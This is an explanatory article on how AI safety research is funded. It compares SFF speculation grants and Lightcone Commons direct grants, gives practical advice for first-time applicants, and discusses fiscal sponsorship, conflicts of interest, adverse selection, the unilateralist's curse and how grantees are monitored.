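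An evaluator can still add an application that no Speculator supported, but this is rare. When Oliver Habryka wrote that SFF required a speculation grant, a commenter on the Lightcone Commons announcement pointed out this exception. Habryka softened his wording but said he would not tell anyone that the grants were optional "in any meaningful way". In *SFF is very suboptimal*, Zach complained that applicants had to submit a second application explaining why they needed money quickly, even if they did not. Ethan Ashkie replied for SFF that this was a question on the same form and that applicants could leave it blank. The form is therefore less of a burden than Zach suggested, but the exchange shows how far the grants have moved from their original purpose.

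The requirement seemed to work well as a filter at first, but it also appears to have missed some groups that evaluators wanted to fund. Mowshowitz thought it greatly improved the quality of applications in 2024, though he was a Speculator as well as an evaluator, so he was judging the choices of a group he belonged to. In the same round, nine groups without a speculation grant got about $2 million of the $19 million recommended. Most of this came from the Fairness Track, three evaluators whom SFF had asked to look for ways that AI could help disadvantaged people. They recommended $2.26 million in total, including about $1.87 million for groups that no Speculator had supported.

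Some of these groups may have applied only because an evaluator invited them, so Speculators did not necessarily see and reject them all. But people whose interests differed from those of most Speculators found most of their preferred projects among groups without an advance. In 2025, when at least two of the Fairness Track's three evaluators were also Speculators, almost none of its money went to such groups. Adding Speculators with other interests seems to help, though it also increases the overlap between Speculators and evaluators.

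In 2026 so many applications passed the filter that, Mowshowitz complained, the evaluators could not keep track of them all. Speculators approved over $8 million in April and May, around the round's deadline, which is more than all the advances shown for the 2025 round. Each had a reason to add promising applications, since a good grant could enlarge their budget. None bore the burden of the extra evaluation time, and 40 people deciding separately had no obvious way to keep the number manageable.

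A speculation grant now means that at least one of about 40 Speculators thought the project was worth $10,000 or more. That distinguishes it from applications nobody supported, but it doesn't help an evaluator much in choosing among 200 projects that all have one. The size of the grant isn't a reliable guide either. Of the five advances above $300,000 in 2025, three were larger than the evaluators' recommendations, while PIBBSS, a research group with an advance of only $20,000, was recommended for just over $1 million. The Speculator's reasons would probably be more informative than the amount, especially if the Speculator said whether the project needed money urgently or just needed to get into the round.

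### Lightcone Commons' direct grants

Lightcone Commons has kept the advance but dropped the entry requirement. A funder that appoints a direct grantor decides how much checking happens before a payment. It can review each grant itself, have Lightcone's staff complete a simple checklist, or let the money go out as soon as possible. It could therefore set different checks for a small grant to a researcher and a large one to a new company.

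For the grantee, the arrangement works much like SFF's. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to the project goes back to the grantor's budget. The project receives only what the round allocates above that amount, and keeps the original $10,000 even if the round allocates nothing.

By default, a speculation grant is simpler for the grantor than an impact future. If Alice made her $50,000 grant this way and the round allocated at least $50,000 to the Beta Institute, her budget would return to $200,000. If the round allocated nothing, her budget would stay at $150,000. The grant would not increase her budget automatically, even if the evaluators rated it highly. Lightcone encourages funders to give more to grantors whose projects do very well, and to refund part of the cost when a project narrowly misses funding, but leaves both decisions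 to the funders.

This removes some of the reward for giving small amounts to projects everybody already likes, since Alice would only get her money back. But on its own it gives her no more credit for an outstanding project than for one that barely deserves $50,000. A cautious grantor could keep a budget going indefinitely by choosing safe projects. Whether Lightcone's grantors take more risks will therefore depend on how generously funders use the optional increases and refunds.

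The two systems also divide the risk differently. At SFF, Tallinn bears the cost when the evaluators decide that an advance was too large. On Lightcone Commons, the funder who appointed the grantor bears the loss if the next round rejects the project. If the round supports it, the project's allocation, which may come from several funders, refills the grantor's budget. This lets one funder act early without paying the whole cost of a project that others also want. It also gives the others a reason to wait, though they would share the cost later if they ranked the project highly.

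Lightcone limited direct grants in its first round. In later rounds, it wants most successful applicants to receive at least part of their money within one or two weeks of applying. Its rounds should also be much more frequent than SFF's, so a grantor could learn what the evaluators thought and have the money to grant again within a few months. The grantor would still be learning how well they had predicted the evaluators' opinions rather than how well the project worked, since projects rarely have much to show after three months.

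## Applying for a first grant

As of December 2026, at least seven funders accept unsolicited applications all year from founders with no track record, including BlueDot Impact and the GTR AI Safety Fund. BlueDot, which began in 2022 by teaching AI safety courses, gave away about $12,000 before 2026 and about $9.14 million in the first ten months of that year, according to Manifund. It depends partly on Coefficient Giving, which gave it $25.6 million in 2025 and later handed its programme for people changing careers over to BlueDot. The GTR fund belongs to a Berlin foundation that the German technology investor Jan Beckers started with his sister Lisa. In September 2026 he committed €50 million to it over three to seven years.

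### What each route asks for and how fast it answers

| Route | Grant size | Application | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000; average about $3,200 | About 15 minutes | 5 days on average |
| BlueDot Seed Grants | $20,000 to $200,000; average about $79,000 | About 45 minutes | About 4 weeks |
| Manifund, all donors | About $42,000 per project on average in 2026 | Public proposal | No set time; sometimes days |
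| Falcon Fund | Mostly $25,000 to $150,000 | Public proposal on Manifund | About a week |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not published | One to three pages and a CV | First reply within 21 days |
| Transformative AI Fund | Mostly $10,000 to $150,000 | Online form | 6 to 8 weeks, at present longer |
| Lightcone Commons | No stated range | Four sections | Mid-January at the earliest |
| SFF speculation grants | $10,000 to $520,000 in 2025 | The full form for SFF's main round | A week at best; no deadline |

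The five-day figure for Rapid Grants is an average of past decisions. The other figures are the times funders tell applicants to expect, and GTR's first reply may be an invitation to a call.

BlueDot's Rapid Grants can pay for living costs, computing, travel or a small event (*Rapid Grants*). BlueDot had made 1,181 of them by November 1 and 1,362 later that month. Those 181 grants in a few weeks were more than the Long-Term Future Fund made in the 11 months to March 2024, though BlueDot's were less than a tenth of the size. Applicants do not need to have taken a BlueDot course, but people who have, or who are already active in the field, are more likely to get a grant.

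Seed Grants suit a new organization better because they cover its first 6 to 12 months. BlueDot's *Grants* lists 19 of them, totaling $1.5 million. BlueDot also offers Career Transition Grants of $20,000 to $200,000, which it decides on in 12 days on average. These are mainly for individuals moving into the field full-time, and BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* directs people with a new project or organization to Seed Grants. Applicants for a Career Transition Grant need to show recent work as well as an intention to switch. They can apply even if they could make the move without the money, as long as they can explain what it would change.

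The Falcon Fund is a $500,000 pot on Manifund led by the regrantor Marcus Abramovitch. Its first five grants totaled $140,000, an average of $28,000, which is close to the bottom of its stated range. On November 1 its page showed $272,000 in contributions and only 17 proposals. A founder should check how much money is left before relying on it.

A public proposal on Manifund may also reach funders that have no application form. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made 28 grants through the site in the first ten months of 2026, averaging about $99,000. Lightcone Commons lists Manifund as one of its sources of applications in *The commons without the tragedy*.

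Anyone starting now has missed the application cutoff for Lightcone's second round, which fell three weeks before the round closes in mid-December. If Lightcone keeps to monthly rounds after that, the next cutoff will fall around Christmas, with decisions in mid-January. If it goes back to quarterly rounds, a December applicant could wait until March.

Some of the field's largest funders are poor places for a beginner to start. Astralis does not accept unsolicited requests, the OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety work, and Macroscopic does not answer most proposals.

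### The odds

Most of these funders do not publish how many applicants they turn down. The best recent figure comes from grantmaking.ai, a project housed under Manifund that gave away $1 million from donor Anton Makiievskyi in July 2026. It funded 33 of 581 applications, or 5.7 percent, with an average grant of $30,303. Its reviewers endorsed 91 applications and screened out 143. Funding all 91 at the average size would have cost about $2.8 million, so the round probably turned away many projects that its reviewers liked. The organizers wrote in an August retrospective that they had "many ideas for the future", but they had not announced a second round by November 1.

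Lightcone Infrastructure's Corrigibility Research Fund pays for work on AI systems that accept correction by people. It had more than 100 applicants in its first round and made eight grants. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted a higher share of applications, 19 percent in the last period for which it published a figure.

These rates are a strong reason to apply widely. With a 5.7 percent chance at each of six funders, an applicant would have about a 30 percent chance of at least one grant (1 − 0.943<sup>6</sup>). At 19 percent each, the chance would be about 72 percent. Both figures assume that the six decisions are independent, but they are not, because a weak proposal is weak at every funder and some people review for several funders. On the other hand, a good applicant has better odds than average, and a round that advertises $1 million to anyone with an idea attracts many hopeless applications.

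### Who can receive the money

| Route | Individuals | For-profit companies | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot | Yes | Seed Grants, in some cases | A partial list of Rapid Grants |
| Manifund and the Falcon Fund | Yes | Yes, after extra checks | The proposal, the grant and the reasons for it |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Yes | Not stated | The names of some grantees |
| Transformative AI Fund | Yes | Not stated | Grants, in a database and promised quarterly reports |
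| Lightcone Commons | Yes | Yes, but some funders pay only for charitable work | Whatever funders and evaluators choose to publish |
| SFF | Only through a fiscal sponsor | Yes, mainly in four countries | Grants, in its announcements |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is the strictest about legal form. Independent researchers need an agreement with a fiscal sponsor before they apply, and companies must already be incorporated and have their own bank account. SFF can pay companies in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and may set stricter conditions for companies elsewhere. By default, grantees must also release their software and other intellectual property under open licences, which founders who hope to sell a product should know before applying.

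According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, Lightcone decides whether an individual's work counts as charitable and, if it does, acts as the fiscal sponsor. It covers the cost from the fee that funders pay. Two researchers therefore don't need to register a charity or a company to apply for a first grant. Most of the routes in the table would let them put that off until they know whether the project works.

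Funders also differ in how private they keep applications. Anyone can read a Manifund proposal. On Lightcone Commons, funders, evaluators and direct grantors can see an application by default, and they may show it to outside referees or mention publicly that someone applied. Applicants should leave out sensitive material and ask evaluators to contact them for it.

### What a fiscal sponsor does

A fiscal sponsor takes over the donor's duty to make sure the money goes to charitable work. In one common arrangement, the project legally becomes part of the sponsor, which hires the researchers, signs contracts and keeps the accounts. In another, the project stays separate, and the sponsor pays out the grant in installments and checks how the project uses the money.

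Ashgro and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity known mainly for helping university research groups, appear as receiving charities in SFF's lists of grants. They pass this money on to projects that have no charitable status, rather than using it for their own work.

Sponsors usually keep a percentage of the grant, commonly 5 to 15 percent. At 10 percent, a project that needs $90,000 has to ask for $100,000. Before signing, founders should ask how long the sponsor takes to accept a project, whether it can pay people where they live, and whether they can take unspent money and their research with them if they later set up their own charity. The first question is the most urgent because the sponsor's checks may take weeks.

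### What holds up payment

An approved grant can still take weeks to arrive. BlueDot pays a lump sum, but only after the grantee submits a claim and passes any required checks. Transfer fees and exchange costs can reduce the amount received. Lightcone told applicants in its first round to expect money within about a month of the decision, or later outside the United States. Much of the avoidable delay comes from small problems, such as a missing tax form or a bank account in a different name from the application. Many countries tax stipends, which leaves the grantee less to live on.

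Some researchers cannot be sure of receiving money because of where they live. BlueDot cannot send money to 23 countries and territories, including China, India and Russia. Lightcone considers payments to India and Russia close to impossible. Sanctions explain some of these exclusions, but the obstacle in India is its tight regulation of foreign donations. SFF can recommend grants to charities in any country that the United States does not treat as an adversary, but a researcher in India would still need a sponsor able to get the money there. Researchers in these places should ask whether a funder can pay them before writing the application.

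### Two researchers with eight weeks of savings

Suppose two researchers want to spend six months testing a way to detect when AI models hide their reasoning. They have no legal entity and live in a country where every funder can send payments. As of Monday, December 7, they have enough savings to last until February 1.

Their budget is $90,000. Stipends of $6,500 a month each come to $78,000, computing costs $7,000, and $5,000 is for travel, bank charges and surprises. They spend the first day writing a two-page plan that they can adapt for every form, then apply in this order:

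| Send to | Date | Answer expected | Money by February 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund, for regrantors and the Falcon Fund | December 8 | From about December 15 | Quite possible |
| BlueDot Seed Grant | December 8 | About January 5 | Possible |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | December 9 | First reply by December 30 | Possible, if no long interviews follow |
| Lightcone Commons | December 10 | Mid-January at the earliest | Unlikely |
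| Transformative AI Fund | December 10 | January 21 to February 4, or later | Unlikely |
| SFF speculation grant | Once a sponsor has agreed | Unknown | Very unlikely |

The applications are ordered by how soon each funder could pay, since all six together should take less than a week. The holidays may add a week to any date. The last three are still worth sending because they could pay for the spring. The pair should write to a sponsor in the first week but should not hold up the other applications while waiting for an answer.

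If both applicants are just moving into the field and each has a distinct role, they could ask BlueDot whether it would prefer two Career Transition Grants of $45,000 to one Seed Grant. Decisions on Career Transition Grants are faster on average. BlueDot redirects applicants who choose the wrong form, so there is little risk in asking. They could also ask about a Rapid Grant to cover a few weeks' rent, but these grants average about $3,200, so they should not plan on getting $20,000.

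### What to tell each funder about the others

Every application should include the same short list of the other funders the pair have asked, with the amount requested from each, any money already promised and when they expect an answer. It should make clear that all the requests are for the same $90,000. A funder would probably notice if the lists differed, because the head of the Transformative AI Fund is also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons and anyone can read proposals on Manifund.

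Applicants sometimes worry that a funder who sees they have applied to five others will wait for one of those to pay. That can happen, but explaining what a partial grant would do and when it would be most useful is a better response than hiding the other applications, because it gives the funder something to decide now. The pair might write that the first $30,000 would pay both of them for two months and produce a first experiment, and that they need to know by January 15 whether to look for jobs.

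They should put both the $30,000 and $90,000 versions in one application. Lightcone asks people not to submit separate applications for plans they could not carry out together, because different funders might pay for different ones.

When applicants receive a grant, they should tell every other funder the same day and lower their remaining requests. As a condition of its 2026 round, grantmaking.ai asked applicants to update their public pages if they received other money. If two funders each offer the full amount, applicants can propose using the second grant to extend the project, but the second funder has to agree.

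### If only $30,000 arrives

Suppose a Manifund regrantor gives $30,000 just before Christmas and no other funder has answered. The money could pay both researchers for two months ($26,000) and leave $4,000 for computing and other expenses. It could instead pay one of them for four months while the other finds paid work.

With five applications still pending, the first plan is better. Their savings last until February 1, and the grant would extend that to about April 1. By then, BlueDot, GTR, the Transformative AI Fund and at least one Lightcone round should have answered. They should spend those months on the experiment most likely to give a result they can show, and cut their other requests to $60,000. They should also choose a date, such as March 1, when one of them will start looking for a job if no more money is coming. If all the other funders had already declined, it would be better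 to pay one person for four months, because the project would have longer to find new support.

Either plan differs from the one they proposed, so they need to check that the regrantor accepts it. BlueDot, for instance, requires written approval for any material change and a short report within 60 days of the work ending.

### Mistakes that appear later

Beginners can easily ask for too little because they may think a modest figure will look responsible. If the request covers stipends but leaves out tax, computing and the sponsor's fee, a researcher may have to take on contract work to pay the rent, and the funder will get less of the work it paid for. BlueDot's average Seed Grant of $79,000 suggests that $90,000 for two people would not look extravagant. Applicants have a good reason to ask for less if a cheaper test would answer their main question, but they should then plan that test rather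 than underfund the expensive one.

Relying on one pending decision is risky. After an encouraging call, founders often stop applying elsewhere, turn down work and, in the sixth week, start sending anxious follow-up emails. Even an announced grant can fall through. On October 3, 2026, three days after publishing its recommendations, SFF withdrew one because of the recipient's public statements, though it had already paid him a speculation grant. Founders should keep their other applications open until the money arrives.

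The third mistake is waiting too long to apply for more money. It usually becomes clear in month five, when the project is going well and has four weeks of money left. If the pair receive $90,000 and start on February 1, they will run out at the end of July. SFF's main round would be too late if it keeps to its 2026 calendar, with applications due in April and recommendations at the end of September. They should start applying again around the beginning of May, with whatever results they have.

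By then they may be able to approach a larger funder. Coefficient Giving offers pre-seed grants of $200,000 to $2 million for developing an idea and building a team over 9 to 18 months. The minimum grant spread over a year is about $16,700 a month, not much more than the $15,000 the pair already spend. The grants are for people who want to start an organization, so they would not suit two researchers who only want to finish a paper. A team that does well can apply for seed funding of $2 million to $20 million after as little as three months. Coefficient Giving automatically filters out submissions that appear to be AI-generated, so founders would do better to write this application themselves.

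## Checks on grantmakers and on the groups they fund

If a Manifund regrantor gives the two researchers $30,000, Manifund's staff will check that the grant is legal and charitable before releasing the money. It is largely up to the regrantor whether anyone phones a former supervisor or asks another funder about the pair. The Long-Term Future Fund and SFF have divided the work similarly, with staff handling the legal side and the person who likes the project deciding how much to find out about the people behind it. After the money is sent, the next serious check may not come until the group asks for more.

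### What the paperwork covers

A grant may need very little paperwork. *Grant Funding Award* is a template letter from SFC, the company that operates SFF's rounds. To accept the money, a recipient supplies bank details and a W-9, the form on which US taxpayers give their legal name and tax number, and confirms that the form shows their true identity. They also promise to spend the grant only on its stated purpose unless SFC agrees to a change in writing, and to cover SFC's costs if their work leads to a legal claim against SFC. The template is undated and names Andrew Critch as chief executive, a job Ethan Ashkie now has, so newer letters may differ. It also doesn't apply to every SFF grant, because SFF pays most speculation grants through a donor-advised fund and uses SFC for some others, such as grants to companies.

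These checks should keep money from going to the wrong person, but they can't show whether an applicant's past results are real or why their last colleagues left. A grantmaker needs references to find that out, and time to collect them. Time was short even at a fund with a committee. In 2020 a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund posted a draft conflict-of-interest policy, *Request for Feedback*, and answered comments on it. The manager wrote that the whole fund could realistically spend no more than an hour together on each grant, and that usually only one or two members knew enough about a project to judge it.

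When one person can approve a grant, colleagues may have no chance to object. SFF expects Speculators to notify one another of their decisions, so a Speculator who once had a bad experience with the applicant may hear about the grant only after someone else has approved it.

### When the applicant is a friend

Alignment is a small field, and the people who know most about a new project often know its founders. The Long-Term Future Fund expected many of its grants to go to people with whom its managers had some past relationship. Under the 2020 draft, managers therefore had to withdraw from very few decisions:

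| Manager's relationship with the applicant | What the draft required |
|---|---|
| Partner now or within the past year; close family | Withdraw from the vote |
| Partner longer ago; housemate | May vote, but the fund tells the public |
| Close friend; partner in a significant project | Disclose, but may vote |
| Ordinary friend | Nothing |

"Close friend" meant someone the manager saw for roughly four hours a month, and "significant project" meant one that had at least $10,000 at stake or had taken more than 50 hours. The charity that housed the fund had a separate draft policy on employers. A manager could not propose a grant to an organization that had employed them at any time in the past 12 months, and could join the decision only to argue against the grant.

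One commenter called the rules too lax and wanted managers to withdraw from every decision involving a close friend or active collaborator. Another argued that withdrawing does little harm, because the manager can still tell colleagues what they know, and the colleagues then have to look into the grant themselves. The manager who posted the draft disagreed, arguing that in practice people who withdraw stop arguing for a grant, so the fund loses its best-informed advocate. The manager added that if the others just take that person's word, their votes mostly reflect trust in a colleague rather than their own judgment of the project.

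This is a fair description of how part-time committees work, but if colleagues could not judge a grant without the manager who had a conflict of interest, their votes can't have been much of a check on grants without conflicts either.

The manager also pointed to Open Philanthropy, which avoided excluding its best-informed staff. Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy* covers perceived conflicts as well as actual ones, and distinguishes one-off conflicts from continuing relationships. But a commenter noted that Open Philanthropy mainly advised a few wealthy individuals, who could presumably ask for private details. Donors to the Long-Term Future Fund could see only what the fund published.

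EA Funds at one point used an unfinished internal policy with nearly the opposite emphasis. Managers who were close friends, close colleagues or housemates of an applicant would normally leave both the discussion and the vote, but nobody had to mention it in the public reports. This protects the decision better but gives donors less information. The policy also allowed an exception for a case much like Joel Becker's grant to his former housemate Rob Long. If the only manager who understood an area lived with the applicant and no other good funder was available, the fund might still make the grant after discussing it with more people.

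Manifund relies mostly on publicity as a check. Regrantors may even fund their own projects, though Manifund examines those grants more closely. Some disclose their connections without prompting. When Lauren Mangla gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, she noted that she worked at the AI Futures Project, which had been collaborating with Lightcone. Austin Chen, who co-runs Manifund, announced in one comment that he was approving a grant to AI Digest, a maker of interactive explanations of AI, and adding $10,000 from his own budget, so anyone can see that he was both checking the grant and helping to fund it. But publicity stops a bad grant only if someone who recognizes the problem reads the page and is willing to contradict a colleague in public. Manifund also advises regrantors to fund people they mentor, so many good grants will involve a relationship that the 2020 draft would have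 counted as a conflict of interest.

SFF's evaluators have declared their conflicts at the start of a round and voted on them as a group, but outsiders can check only part of this. For the 2025 round, SFF named nine of its 12 evaluators, among them Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which received a speculation grant for the same round. Outsiders can ask how SFF handled that conflict, but they can't do the same for the three evaluators who stayed anonymous or the two anonymous ones in 2026. Anonymity probably makes it easier to turn down acquaintances, which is useful in a field this small.

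The Long-Term Future Fund's last grants raised the same issue. Oliver Habryka was both a manager of the fund and the head of Lightcone Commons, through which the fund planned to distribute about $2 million. Lightcone waived its fees, which would have been about $100,000 at the full rate, to avoid any appearance of a conflict. A commenter on EA Funds' announcement approved of the waiver but thought the choice of recipients posed a more important conflict, since many were bound to be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

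### What earlier funders already know

A funder that follows every rule on conflicts of interest can still make poor grants if other funders have already taken the best applicants, a problem known as adverse selection. Suppose 100 groups apply to an experienced funder and 20 of them deserve a grant. The funder supports 16 of those 20 and 8 of the other 80. Of the 76 groups left, only 4 deserve money. All 76 then apply to a new funder, which approves half of the deserving groups and a quarter of the rest, making 2 good grants and 18 poor ones. If it had seen all 100 applications first, the same approval rates would have produced 10 good grants and 20 poor ones.

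Linchuan Zhang, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, described real applications in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023), altering details to protect the applicants. In one, an academic proposed what sounded like a new line of safety research. None of the managers knew the field, so Zhang asked a respected scientist in a neighbouring one, who said the idea was a common line of inquiry there. Another application had several endorsements, but the managers could not work out how the project differed from ordinary research on making AI more capable. Another funder had rejected the third applicant over serious doubts about the project leader's competence, in a field where mistakes could be dangerous.

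In one case, Zhang investigated an applicant after a colleague had heard rumours about them, and decided he was not comfortable recommending the grant. He says that credible evidence of plagiarism, faked data, broken contracts or harm to colleagues, for example, can count against someone's character. A carefully written proposal would not reveal any of these. Many of the projects in his list later got money from other funders or private donors.

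But Zhang also gives an example of how caution can do more harm than good. He had minor worries about an applicant's history and was still looking into them when another funder gave the applicant money, apparently without the same checks. He followed up later and was reasonably sure that none of his worries had come true.

A new funder can't tell much from the fact that an attractive project has no money. Other funders may never have looked at it, or they may have declined it for a very good reason, a bad one, or one that doesn't matter to this funder. The obvious remedy is to ask them, but according to Zhang, other funders often don't think to do so.

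Chen said in the comments that Manifund had checked with the Long-Term Future Fund or Lightspeed on 2 of its first 20 or so grants. He thought checking was worthwhile for grants above about $50,000. For smaller grants, each enquiry interrupts someone, and the applicant has to wait for the slowest person to reply. A funder that works in rounds can ask about 40 applicants at once, but one that decides continuously has to ask about them one by one. Caleb Parikh added that his fund and one team at Open Philanthropy had been comparing notes for about a year, though data protection made this difficult for most applications.

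A commenter called Yellow objected to funders exchanging private warnings at all. Yellow argued that a funder should make any serious accusation, such as one of faking data, in public, and that funders should each form their own view on matters of judgement. Otherwise, in Yellow's view, an applicant can lose every source of funding because of one person's opinion, without knowing about it or being able to respond.

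Zhang's rule falls in between. He would pass on things another funder could not easily find out, such as the result of an unpublished project, the findings of an investigation into someone's character, or an outside expert's view that "novel" work is routine. He would not pass on only the fact that an application scored too low, or an opinion of published research, which the other funder can read for itself. This seems about right, because funders who share only their verdicts copy one another's mistakes, and an unusual applicant then gains nothing from having several places to apply.

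Three years later, Zach suggested in *SFF is very suboptimal* that SFF might not be set up to deal with adverse selection.

### When the most optimistic grantmaker decides

Too many independent funders can cause problems even if none of them has turned a project down. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that when any one of several well-meaning people can do something that affects everybody, it will happen more often than it should. The person who acts will usually be the one with the highest estimate of the benefits, and the highest of several estimates is probably too high.

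The size of the effect depends on the rule for approving grants. Suppose five grantmakers each estimate the value of two projects, one that would do 1 unit of harm and one that would do 1 unit of good. Their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 unit, so each grantmaker has about a one in six chance of thinking the harmful project is good.

| Rule | Chance of funding the harmful project | Chance of funding the good project |
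|---|---|---|
| One particular grantmaker decides | 16% | 84% |
| Any of the five can approve | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| Any of the five can approve, but only with an estimate above +1 | 11% | 97% |
| The average of all five estimates must be above zero | 1.3% | 98.7% |

Averaging does best here, but it requires five people to study each project, which the Long-Term Future Fund rarely managed. The third rule needs no meeting, because each grantmaker only has to remember that four others could also say yes, and ask for a better project than they would if they were deciding alone. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* similarly argues that the curse depends on how agents reason, and that people are wrong to treat it as universal.

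The table also assumes that all five are equally well informed. If one is an expert and the others are guessing, averaging their opinions mostly adds noise to the expert's, so it makes more sense to let the expert decide. Regranting depends on such cases being common. Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people who can act alone defer more to the group. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* replies that unilateral action has often been valuable, and quotes Bostrom and colleagues' admission that history does not clearly support the principle.

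The curse matters little for most first grants, because a failed one will probably waste a trip to a conference. Commenters on Zhang's post disagreed about the rest. Chen compared early grants to the first investments in startups, where missing one Facebook costs more than backing 99 failures. Jeff Kaufman answered that an investor can lose only the stake, while a grantmaker could fund a combative spokesperson who puts people off, or someone careless with dangerous information.

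Chen accepted that this can happen but thought the best projects were probably much better than the worst were bad. In his example, one project out of 100 is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each and the rest about nothing, so funding them all gains 600. If two were worth +1,000 each and three −1,000 each, funding them all would lose 1,000, and he agreed that careful filtering would then matter a lot.

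Even his favourable case supports some checking. A check that stopped all four harmful projects would add 400, so it would be worth having if it had less than a 40 percent chance of also stopping the best project. A phone call to a former employer probably meets that standard, but requiring three senior researchers to like the idea might not. Chen says his own company, Manifold, looked "pretty sketchy" when it applied for an early grant. The startup accelerator Y Combinator turned it down.

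### SFF's veto and the 2026 round

Under the S-Process, no evaluator can block a grant that another evaluator wants to make, but SFC can refuse to carry one out. SFF's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains that SFC takes responsibility for the effects of the grants it facilitates, and may decline one if the possible harm seems to outweigh the benefits. To help decide when to decline, SFC asked a panel of outside organizations in 2026 for positive or negative opinions on 30 to 35 disputed proposals. Nine organizations took part, and four agreed to be named publicly: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation.

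SFC at first gave Speculators and Evaluators the impression that the panel voted on grants and could veto them. It later said that the panel's opinions were not binding and that internal confusion had caused the miscommunication, for which Ashkie took responsibility. In a September 9 update quoted by Manifund, Ashkie said that the round's process had caused delays, confusion and "backlash from some Evaluators". SFC had also not made some of the grants that Evaluators recommended. SFC does not want to work with people who spread calls for violence, or to recommend funding for work that would foreseeably make public debate about AI more inflamed and coarse.

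Evaluators had already voiced some of their frustration publicly. Zach complained that confusing new eligibility rules, including some meant to keep advocacy projects from taking a large share of the money, wasted evaluation time. Another evaluator replied that SFF had suggested waiting for its final policy in September before writing about their biggest concern.

SFC asks nine organizations for their opinions on the riskiest proposals. This is a sensible response to the unilateralist's curse, since any one of a dozen evaluators can get a project funded. But SFC invited organizations that it had worked with or recommended for funding, and it particularly values the views of those active in the same area as the proposed grant, so they may be judging their competitors or critics. SFC tells Speculators and evaluators how many opinions were positive and negative, while only its staff and the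 funders see who gave which. This lets the organizations speak freely, but evaluators can't tell whether an objection came from a rival of the applicant.

SFC expects to decline more grants and consult the panel more often if AI causes increasing turmoil, so the panel will probably matter more in future. Evaluators would waste less work if they knew at the start of a round what SFC would refuse.

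On October 3, SFF withdrew a grant recommendation it had already announced for John Wentworth, an alignment researcher. SFF said it had since learned of public statements by Wentworth that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". The funders would not pay the rest of the recommended amount, but Wentworth had already received a speculation grant. SFF's stated reason did not concern the quality of Wentworth's research or how the speculation grant had been spent. Manifund's account does not identify the statements or include a reply from Wentworth, so it is hard for an outsider to judge whether SFF was right.

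### After the money arrives

SFF could withhold part of Wentworth's money because it had not paid everything at once. Some funders plan for this by paying in instalments, or tranches, and releasing each one when the grantee has made enough progress. Paying a $60,000 grant in two halves limits the loss to $30,000 if the grantee disappears after the first payment. But a researcher guaranteed only three months' pay may keep looking for other jobs, and someone has to judge the work in the third month, when the only result may be a failed first experiment.

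SFC's template letter has no terms for instalments or repayment. It has a blank for describing the reports a grantee must send, "if any". SFC could presumably object if it found out that a company had spent the money on something else, since that would break the agreement. The letter also gives SFC no right to see a group's accounts or to know who is on its board, and it includes nothing about how the group treats its staff.

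A fiscal sponsor fills part of this gap by keeping the accounts and, in some arrangements, employing the researchers. The gap is widest when a group has just registered its own charity and the board is the two founders and perhaps a friend. The regrantor who gave the first $20,000 is not an obvious person for an employee to tell about a complaint against a founder, and may have no power except to refuse the next request.

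Larger foundations usually expect more contact with grantees. In *Our Approach to Due Diligence* (2026), the MacArthur Foundation describes checks before and during a grant and acknowledges that grantees deal with it from a weaker position. A regrantor with five hours a month could not carry out such checks for every travel grant.

Donors can find little published information about how grants turned out. The Long-Term Future Fund's last report explaining its grants covered May 2023 to March 2024. The fund operated for more than two years after that, but its database lists the later grants without that kind of explanation. Manifund publishes much more about why regrantors liked projects, but its index of regrants lists only the date, regrantor, project, amount and some of the regrantors' comments. To learn which projects finished or sent in a final report, a donor would have to look through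 201 projects one at a time.

At SFF, the evaluators change and nobody is responsible for following an applicant from one year to the next, according to Zach. An evaluator may not know that an applicant submitted almost the same plan the year before.

Outside reviewers mostly examine the funders rather than the groups they fund. Giving What We Can evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023, but it does not evaluate individual charities. A donor who followed its advice relied on Giving What We Can's view of the fund, the fund's view of its lead manager's work, and the manager's view of a few references. Each of these judgements may have been reasonable, but none required anyone to visit the group.

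Zhang's examples again provide the most direct evidence of grants going wrong. One applicant had received an earlier research grant, produced no results, not even negative ones, and never explained why. Another had delivered work so mediocre that the managers preferred to spend the money elsewhere. Zhang altered and sometimes merged his cases, so they can't show how often this happens. He says funders keep such cases private because some of the information is confidential, writing it up takes time, publishing it can look like bullying someone with less power, and it may frighten off good applicants. A funder may therefore have made many bad grants without reporting any.

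Yellow suggested a partial solution, at least for large grants. A funder could publish what each grant achieved, even if it achieved nothing, as an account of the funder's own performance rather than an attack on the grantee. For small grants to individuals, Yellow would overlook a single failure and let the person try again elsewhere.

### When light monitoring is enough

There is a good argument for not monitoring small grants. Suppose that following up on a grant properly takes 10 hours at $100 an hour, that 3 percent of grantees would otherwise misuse half their money, and that the follow-up prevents half of that loss. The funder then spends $1,000 to save an average of 0.75 percent of the grant, which is $150 on a grant of $20,000. Monitoring breaks even at a grant size of about $133,000. For it to break even on the $20,000 grant, about one grantee in five would have to misuse the money,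 and a funder with that problem should change how it chooses grantees.

The calculation covers only money. It leaves out harm to staff or the public, which has little to do with the size of the grant, and it leaves out what a funder learns from seeing how its choices turned out. The funder can learn some of this from a one-page report at the end of the grant, which takes far less than 10 hours.

Funders can also review a grantee's work when the grantee applies for renewal. A researcher who lives on six-month grants has to show results twice a year, as Logan Smith did to the Long-Term Future Fund. Zhang thought that mediocre results from an earlier grant were perhaps the most common reason for rejection among his examples. Reviewing work at renewal adds almost no work for the funder, who has to read the new application anyway.

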